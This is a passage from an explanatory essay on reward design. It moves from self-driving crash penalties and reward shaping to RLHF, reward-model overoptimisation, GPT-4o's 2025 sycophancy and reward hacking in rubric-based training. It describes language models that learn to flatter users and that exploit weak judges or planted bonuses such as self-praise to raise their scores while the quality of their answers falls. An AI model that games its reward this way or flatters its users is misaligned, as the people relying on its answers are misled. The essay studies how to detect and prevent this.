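With c at 10 and trips of 10 km, the reward favours driving even if the car crashes every 105 km. For comparison, their estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, which multiplies the usual crash rate at that age by 37, implies about one crash every 2,000 km. For the reward to require even that standard on 10 km trips, c would have to be about 200. If each trip were a single 20-metre turn, c would have to be about 100,000.

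Real rewards often charge for time as well, so staying parked doesn't score 0. The general rule is to find the probability p of a successful trip at which

p × R(success) + (1 − p) × R(crash) = R(parked)

For the left turn, p is 0.835, so driving has a higher expected reward than waiting at any crash probability below 16.5%. The penalty for a crash is 10 and the bonus for success is 1, as in the simple example, but a car that waits out the 20-second time limit also loses a point. This small penalty almost doubles the tolerated risk. The indifference point is one crash every 110 metres.

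The reward function for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine. Its indifference point is a crash probability of 3.8%, or one crash every 1.02 km, which is about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate. The, indifference point is this high partly because the car loses a point for every second it stands still, up to 120 seconds. Halving that limit would move the indifference point to about one crash every 3 km, still hundreds of times the teenager's rate.

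These figures don't predict how often the trained cars would crash. All nine rewards give a completed trip more points than a crash, so a car that could learn to drive perfectly would gain nothing by crashing. The size of the crash penalty matters when being safer means giving something up, for example when passing close to a cyclist would save a few seconds, or when thick fog makes it better not to set off.

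Designers have a practical reason for keeping the penalty for crashing low. A car that has just started learning crashes often, and with a realistic penalty it may learn that never moving is its best option. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Both seem reasonable, but they leave testing them to future work.

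Choosing the true value is a separate problem. The ACAS X team inferred its weights from aviation experts' choices between designs. Knox and colleagues instead propose expressing every outcome in money, so that designers can add them up. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure was $11.6 million per statistical life, so avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of a death is worth $11.60. Other outcomes are harder to price. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if there was never any danger. Progress is also hard to value. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

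### Hints that don't change the goal

Some terms in a driving reward measure what people want from a drive, such as avoiding collisions or saving fuel. Others are hints about how to drive, such as a penalty for straying from the middle of the lane. Designers add these hints, a practice called reward shaping, because learning from the final result alone is slow, as it was for the Dota 2 program. The reward functions in the 13 papers that used shaping also penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead and having the turn signal on.

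Hints can conflict with the goal. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who looks about to step into the road. The racing-game reward kept cars near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this was partly why the cars didn't take the best line. Knox and colleagues distinguish hints from goals by whether pursuing them at the expense of another goal can make a drive better overall. Using more fuel to avoid a collision can, but accepting a higher risk of collision to stay in the middle of the lane can't.

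In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of hint leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a potential, Φ(s), which is a rough guess at how promising that state is. If the car moves from s to s′, it receives

new reward = original reward + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the number of kilometres still to go. The car gains a point for each kilometre it gets closer and loses a point for each kilometre it moves away, so driving in a circle adds nothing to its score. If the designer rewarded progress without penalising moves away from the destination, the car could gain points on every lap, a mistake several designers have made.

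The hints also have to add up to the same total however the trip ends. The designer can ensure this by setting the potential to 0 once a trip is over. A taxi that starts 10 km away and arrives collects 10 points in hints. If it crashes halfway, it has collected 5, and the jump in potential from −5 to 0 adds another 5. A taxi that stays parked until time runs out collects all 10 at the end. Every total rises by the same amount, so their order can't change. In general,

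new total = original total − Φ(starting state)

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that, for tasks with no end point, this method preserves the ranking of all courses of events that share a starting point, not just the best one. The starting point matters because a taxi that starts 2 km from its destination collects only 2 points in hints, so adding the hints could change how its trip ranks against the 10 km trip.

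### Why experts get rewards wrong

Designers often don't separate hints from goals because they adjust the whole reward at once. They train a car, watch it drive, change some weights and try again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

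Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a simple game. A character moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Unlike driving, the game has an objective score, so the researchers could measure how well each reward worked.

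The researchers trained programs on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the programs achieved the real aim during training. They then changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again. If the rewards that worked well with one setting also worked well with the other, the correlation between the two rankings would be near 1. When the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation was 0.07. With 107 rewards and four different algorithms, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward produced an average of about 139,000 steps without hunger during training with one algorithm and about 15,000 with another.

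A reward that works well with one algorithm but badly with others is overfitted to that algorithm. This could easily affect driving, where a team may tune a reward in short training runs and then use it in a longer run or with a newer algorithm. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because a reward tuned for one puts the others at a disadvantage.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for the same game.

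- 16 of the 30 (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the real aim when the food and water were far apart.
- 15 of 22 (68%) overfitted their reward. The other eight had tried only one reward or had submitted one that failed even in the easiest layouts.
- 97% added hints, although every algorithm on offer could learn the game without them.

The second figure may slightly overstate the problem. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if any of the person's earlier attempts did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the person had never planned to use that algorithm. The first figure is more worrying because it concerns which behaviour the reward favours, and a better algorithm could not correct that.

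The main cause was that people judged each situation separately. Most of the experts (83%) reasoned roughly that being fed and not thirsty is best and being hungry and thirsty is worst, then spaced the numbers accordingly. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One person gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and never eat, even though the reward looks sensible.

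A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids. If the character stays by the water, it earns 0.3 on most steps and loses 1 on the occasional step when it is thirsty, for an average of about 0.18 a step. If it sets off for the food and arrives before getting thirsty, it earns 2.7 on the way and about 9 while eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The round trip therefore earns 2.7 points in about 27 steps, or 0.1 a step. On most trips, the character gets thirsty before it reaches the food.

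The CARLA reward has the same fault. The car earns a point for every metre it drives, so a reward that looks small beside a penalty for leaving the lane is added hundreds of times on every trip.

The study used one small game, and seven of the experts were undergraduates. But driving rewards have more terms, and their designers can't check them against an objective score, so mistakes are probably at least as common in driving rewards.

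### Measuring agreement with a person

The parking check looks at a single pair of trips. Muslimani and colleagues extended the idea to any number of pairs with a measure called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person says which trip in each pair is better, and the designer adds up the reward for each trip to see whether it gives the same answer. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

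- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X is the number of pairs that are tied only under the reward.
- Y is the number that are tied only for the person.

The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. For example, suppose a passenger ranks completing the trip first, staying parked second and crashing last. The CARLA reward also ranks completing the trip above both alternatives, so P is 2, but it ranks crashing above staying parked, so Q is 1. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. If the reward scored crashing and staying parked equally, X would be 1, Q would be 0 and the coefficient would be 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

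The coefficient depends heavily on which trips the person compares. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a completed trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. On these three trips the coefficient is 1. They then add a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing. Its expected score is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward and the person now agree on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient falls to 0.67. Comparing only the three certain outcomes would not have shown that this reward ranks driving above staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

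The coefficient also gives every pair of trips equal weight. Twelve trips form 66 pairs, and a reward that gets only one pair wrong scores 0.97, whether the mistake concerns a slightly slower route or a fatal collision. A designer should therefore look at the individual disagreements as well as the overall score.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 people who worked with reinforcement learning, using a version of the food and water game. In each round, participants saw two rewards and a ranking of 12 example games, and had to pick the reward that would train a better program. They picked correctly 65% of the time without help and 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient. They also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient (1.96 rather than 3.19 on a scale from 1 to 7). But the ranking came from the game's objective score, which stood in for an expert's opinion.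 The study shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but not how much it helps with the inconsistent rankings that real people give.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) at Sony AI gave 11 practitioners the harder task of choosing all eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Participants saw 15 pairs of landings in which one of the researchers had already chosen the better landing. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change to the weights, and five saw only the total reward for each landing. Landers trained on the first group's rewards touched down on the target 63% of the time, against 20% for the second group's.

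The difference was barely statistically significant and rests on very few people. The second group's average and standard error were both 0.20, which with five people is possible only if one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the group's average would have been about 0.40. People who saw the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it saved them little work.

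### Learning a driving style from choices

Because tuning by hand took so long, Muslimani and colleagues also had a computer adjust the reward to raise the coefficient directly. The coefficient itself changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise, so they replaced each agreement or disagreement with a smooth curve. For each pair, the loss is

1 − tanh(α × (R(preferred trip) − R(other trip)))

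The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steep it is. The loss is close to 0 if the reward clearly agrees with the person's judgement and close to 2 if it clearly disagrees.

This loss differs from the usual one for the Bradley–Terry model when a person gives a wrong answer. The usual loss is about 5 if the reward for the rejected trip is higher by 5 points, and about 10 if it is higher by 10, so one careless answer can pull the weights a long way. With the new loss, a single answer never adds more than 2. Muslimani and colleagues proved that wrong answers don't change the best reward, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. But the proof applies in the limit as α grows without bound, where the curve turns back into a jump and the computer can no longer follow its slope, so designers get only part of this protection in practice.

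In three standard simulated tasks, including the moon lander, the new loss performed at least as well as the usual one. The researchers also tried it in Gran Turismo 7, part of the racing game series for which Sony's engineers had earlier hand-coded a reward for overtaking. The learned rewards produced driving styles that matched the stated preferences more closely, and differed from each other more clearly, than those from the usual method. This is promising for qualities such as etiquette or smoothness, which are easier to recognise than to write down. But tests in a racing game can't show whether a learned reward penalises a rare collision appropriately. Knox and colleagues recommend applying their checks to learned rewards too, and designers could also apply them to reward code written by a language model.

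Designers also have to choose the scenes in which to test a reward, and the obvious choices can miss faults. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that picks the next driving scene for a designer to examine. In one case it picked a road with only two other vehicles. A standard measure rated the scene as easy, but the reward led the car to crash. Over six sets of starting scenes, the method recovered better rewards than picking scenes at random or picking the hardest ones. A program with known weights stood in for the designer in these tests, so the results don't show how well a person would use the scenes.

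Road tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on the reward. Knox and colleagues describe two measures based on reports that California required from companies testing self-driving cars: miles per collision and miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the car's self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Each measure covers only distance and one kind of bad event, and safety drivers can affect both, since a nervous driver who takes over early will lower the miles per disengagement but may raise the miles per collision.

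Collisions are also too rare for a short test to measure their rate reliably. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once every 2,000 km, the drunk teenager's standard, a company needs about 6,000 km without a crash. For a standard of one crash every million kilometres, it needs about 3 million. Changing the reward can alter how the car drives, so kilometres driven before the change may no longer count. By contrast, calculating the reward for a parked car takes a few minutes.

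## Training language models on human ratings and written rubrics

There is no formula for what makes a reply to a worried parent or an essay on the French Revolution good, so nobody can calculate its reward by hand. Developers of language models instead build rewards from people's choices between two answers and from written lists of what a good answer should contain. People can't read every answer the model writes during training, so a second model usually gives the scores. The language model may then learn to raise its scores without writing better answers.

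### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people's choices between pairs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train programs on video games and simulated robots. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The program acted, and a learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the reward that a neural network predicted.
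2. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. A computer refitted the network to all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model with an added 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand. On some tasks, training on people's comparisons worked better than training on the task's real reward, perhaps because people gave credit for partial progress. Christiano and colleagues found that it helped to keep collecting comparisons during training. People then judged the program's latest behaviour, so it couldn't go on exploiting a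 fault in the predicted reward.

For a language model, the usual procedure has four steps:

1. People write example answers, and developers train the model to imitate them. This produces the starting model.
2. The starting model writes several answers to each prompt, and people choose between pairs of them.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. This is a language model altered to give each answer a single number.
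4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise that number, often with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

With the penalty, the training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The trained model gives that answer with probability π and the starting model with probability π₀. If the starting model gives an answer 1% of the time and the trained model gives it 20% of the time, the ratio π/π₀ is 20, and its logarithm is about 3. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has drifted from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kind of text that people compared, where the reward model is most reliable.

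Lambert writes that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of quality into a single number. A change to an answer can improve it on one dimension and worsen it on another, and the reward model's errors sometimes determine whether the score rises or falls.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is trained to score higher and higher on a reward model. They needed a true score for comparison, but human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model.

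They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

In these formulas, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast that improvement diminishes. This β is unrelated to the drift penalty. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gain is 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to 0.8 at d = 4. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when the reward model picks from about 1,400 answers. Beyond that, picking from more answers makes the chosen one worse on average, although its score from the small reward model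 keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The drift penalty did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on the settings they used.

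Unlike human raters' labels, the gold model's labels were all consistent, so careless labelling can't explain why the learned reward failed under optimisation. But the gold model was built like the models trained to imitate it, and the curves for human raters could have a different shape.

Later work extended the curves in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve, although GPT-4 now judged the quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer should let a model drift, given the number of human comparisons used to build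 the reward. Gao and colleagues had found the effect of that number less regular than the effect of model size.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

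In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

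For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and the added signal is user feedback, with users giving a thumbs-up to 60% of frank answers and 90% of flattering ones.

| Weight on thumbs-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The main signal still prefers the frank answer in every row. Once the weight on thumbs-up passes two-thirds, training favours flattery.

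Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It had to weigh the good test results against the testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

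The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI says these tests look at side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. The update had just trained the model on that last kind of feedback, so the test would probably have gone well even if the answers had become worse in other ways. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't come from a score.

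The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It would also test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. The first account includes a plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight in the reward. That would address the fault directly, but satisfaction over months is harder to measure than a button press.

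OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for the weights or the test results, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal rather than the other changes.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually with points for each, so a reader can see what the reward favours, which a thumbs-up doesn't show. Experts write some rubrics. For example, physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing models. Training takes many more prompts than that, so language models write most training rubrics. RubricHub, which two of the experiments below used, is a collection of rubrics whose criteria were generated automatically from reference answers. Its medical rubrics average about 30 criteria each.

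A judge model reads the prompt, the answer and the rubric, and says for each criterion whether the answer meets it. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add up the points like this:

reward = (points for merits present + points for faults avoided) / (total points, ignoring signs)

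These experiments use a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a 16-criterion rubric from RubricHub for the question of what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Suppose each criterion is worth one point and the model writes two answers. The short answer gives the right ages in four sentences. The long answer gives the same ages, then adds headings, a numbered list of anatomical factors and a false reassurance that an older child with a sore elbow doesn't need to see a doctor.

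| Criteria in the rubric | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the common, peak and outer ages correctly (6) | 6 | 6 |
| Identifies the condition by a medical name (1) | 1 | 1 |
| Uses both medical names at least twice (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Has a section titled "Upper Age Limit" (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Explains the anatomy, with a list and a set phrase (5) | 0 | 5 |
| Is brief and stays on the subject (2) | 2 | 0 |
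| Total out of 16 | 9 | 14 |

The long answer scores 0.88 against 0.56, although it is worse for a parent and possibly dangerous. The judge applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric gives five points for unrequested anatomy and deducts none for false advice. If the rubric's writer had added a fault worth −8 points for advice that could delay treatment, the short answer would score (9 + 8)/24, or 0.71, and the long one 14/24, or 0.58. Any penalty above five points would rank the answers correctly, but the writer would have to anticipate the fault.

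### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

A model can gain undeserved points when the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two causes. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on the training.

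Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but the whole panel rejected, weighting each criterion by its points.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
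| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Best score on HealthBench | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.316 at the end |

Part of the rise under the weak judge may come from the judge's ordinary errors rather than from the model exploiting it, because those errors make up a larger share of new credits as the model runs out of criteria it can really learn to meet. The HealthBench scores are more convincing evidence of exploitation, because after step 200 the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement while its training reward kept rising.

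Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, the judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted something only loosely related to the criterion.

Consulting the panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. The gap between the likelihoods with and without the rubric narrows as the model learns what the rubric rewards. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so a developer could use this as a signal to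 stop training.

A better judge didn't solve the second problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel applied the rubrics and preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without seeing a rubric, they preferred the starting model's on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise. With the weak judge, the overall loss of quality was about twice as large in medicine and five times as large in science.

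The way the rubrics divide their points probably explains this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something accounted for 90.2% of the points, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content accounted for only 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second fell slightly. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones, much like the long answer about the elbow. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this is a correlation. They didn't test the explanation by retraining the model on a rubric with more points for avoiding faults.

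No person compared whole answers, and the model-made measures disagree. With the strong judge, the trained model kept improving on HealthBench until training ended, but the judges without rubrics rated it as getting worse. HealthBench awards 76% of its points for content an answer should include, so it may have the same fault as the rubrics. Model judges usually favour long answers, which makes their preference for the shorter ones here more credible. The panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but that check covered only individual criteria. Each setting had only one training run. Having doctors compare pairs of whole answers could show which measure is closer to the truth.

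### Planting a bias to watch it spread

In ordinary training, a judge's biases are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one bias at a time to watch a model discover it. One judge scored each answer against the rubric. A second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer contained a particular irrelevant feature. The four features were a set of particular words, a certain layout, a blessing, and the model's praise of its own answer. The researchers tested each feature on a 4-billion-parameter model, once with instruction-following tasks and once with medical tasks.

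The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, where its reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. It never adopted the rewarded feature in the other two runs, one of which rewarded blessings in the instruction tasks and the other layout in the medical tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced these features in those tasks and would have needed more training to learn that they raised its reward.

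The step at which a feature began to spread ranged from 68 for blessings in medical answers to 478 for self-praise in the instruction tasks. Features that already tended to appear in good answers generally spread sooner, because ordinary training makes good answers more common, and these features with them. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers early on, so it spread late in both sets of tasks, but it then did the most damage. On HealthBench, the starting model scored 42.8, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

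A developer who checks only the first few hundred steps may miss hacking that starts later. Wang and colleagues built a program that compares early and late answers in the training records, without access to the separate scores. It estimated when the hacking began in all six runs, and its estimates fell within or close to the range the researchers had calculated. Two simpler monitors, which checked each step in isolation, each missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

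The researchers knew exactly what the bias was, so these experiments show clearly what effects a bias can have. They provide less evidence about how fast hacking develops in practice, where a judge's biases may be weaker and less consistent than a fixed bonus. The "clean" score also came from a model judge with its own biases, and all the runs used one small model.

### Dropping criteria at random

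Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random share of a prompt's criteria at each training step and scoring every answer in the group on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only some of the time.

Suppose two answers each lead the group by 4 points, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Training progresses more slowly on a noisier signal, so it should favour answers that are better on several criteria. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

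They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested them on new prompts with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

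| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in science look real, since dropout helped in all six comparisons, by up to 7 points, but the gains in medicine could be noise. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. The first run scored 26.2, which gives the largest medical gain in the table. The second scored 23.1, slightly below the model without dropout.

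The same problem affects a refinement called block dropout, which removes similar criteria together. The elbow rubric shows why this might help. Yang and colleagues group four of its five anatomy criteria into one block. If each criterion has a separate 50% chance of being dropped, all four are dropped only about 6% of the time, and otherwise the numbered list or the set phrase can still earn points. Dropping them as a block removes all four half the time. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons that Yang and colleagues tabulate. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, however, they used the later run of each method, where block dropout led by 2.8 points, rather than the earlier runs, where it trailed by 1.1.

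Even in science, dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Its peak was about 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have got most of the benefit without changing the reward. That requires regular checks by a judge that Yang and colleagues put at 20 times the cost of the training judge, or a cheap warning like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose. Dropout also can't add a criterion the rubric lacks, so no selection of the 16 criteria would penalize the false reassurance about the older child's elbow.

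### What companies reported using in 2026

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies training data, say that weak judges remain a common choice for rubric training, partly because strong ones cost much more to run. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese technology company Huawei, describes a more cautious design for questions about images. Several leading models propose criteria for each question, and another step merges them into one list.

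The method then uses a judge only for criteria that software can't check. If a criterion concerns something definite, such as a time or a position in the image, a model copies the value from the answer and software compares it with the correct value. This model doesn't receive the correct value, so it can't fill in what the answer left out. For other criteria, a judge compares the answer with a reference text and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge doesn't receive the image, because it might work out the solution itself and credit the answer for it.

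Huawei's designers also limited how far points earned on some criteria could make up for points lost on others. An answer got a reward of 0 if it failed any criterion marked as essential or ran over the length limit. The team did not penalize the model for drifting from the starting model. Instead, they saved a copy every 100 steps and kept the one with the best average on 15 public tests.

With three different sets of training questions, this design averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on those tests, against 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training that rewarded only a correct final answer. The saved copies of the models were chosen using the same tests, which probably inflated both methods' scores. Most of the tests also have definite answers, in subjects such as mathematics, counting and reading charts, so the gains don't show that the method would improve medical advice or essays. Ordinary software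 could check few of the criteria for those. The long answer about the elbow would have scored 0 under an essential criterion against unsafe advice, but only if one of the models writing the rubric had included that criterion and the judge had recognised the advice as unsafe.

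## Why a proxy can fail once it is optimised, and what limits the damage

When developers train a language model against a rubric, its answers can improve for a while and then get worse, even as their scores keep rising. To see how this happens in a much simpler case, suppose a clinic divides one unit of staff time between phone calls (a) and home visits (b), so that a + b = 1. Both help patients, with diminishing returns, and the intended outcome is √a + √b. The clinic records only the calls, so its proxy reward is √a.

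| Time on calls (a) | Proxy reward | Intended outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a = 0.2, moving a hundredth of the staff time from visits to calls adds about 0.011 to the benefit of calls and takes about 0.006 from the benefit of visits. The gain and the loss are equal at a = 0.5. Beyond that point patients lose more than they gain, but the proxy keeps rising until there are no visits left.

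### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that cause this, which often occur together.

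The clinic has an extremal problem. If it has always spent between 10% and 40% of its time on calls, its records will show better outcomes with more calls, because the relationship reverses only outside that range. Sometimes the measuring instrument itself fails at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit.

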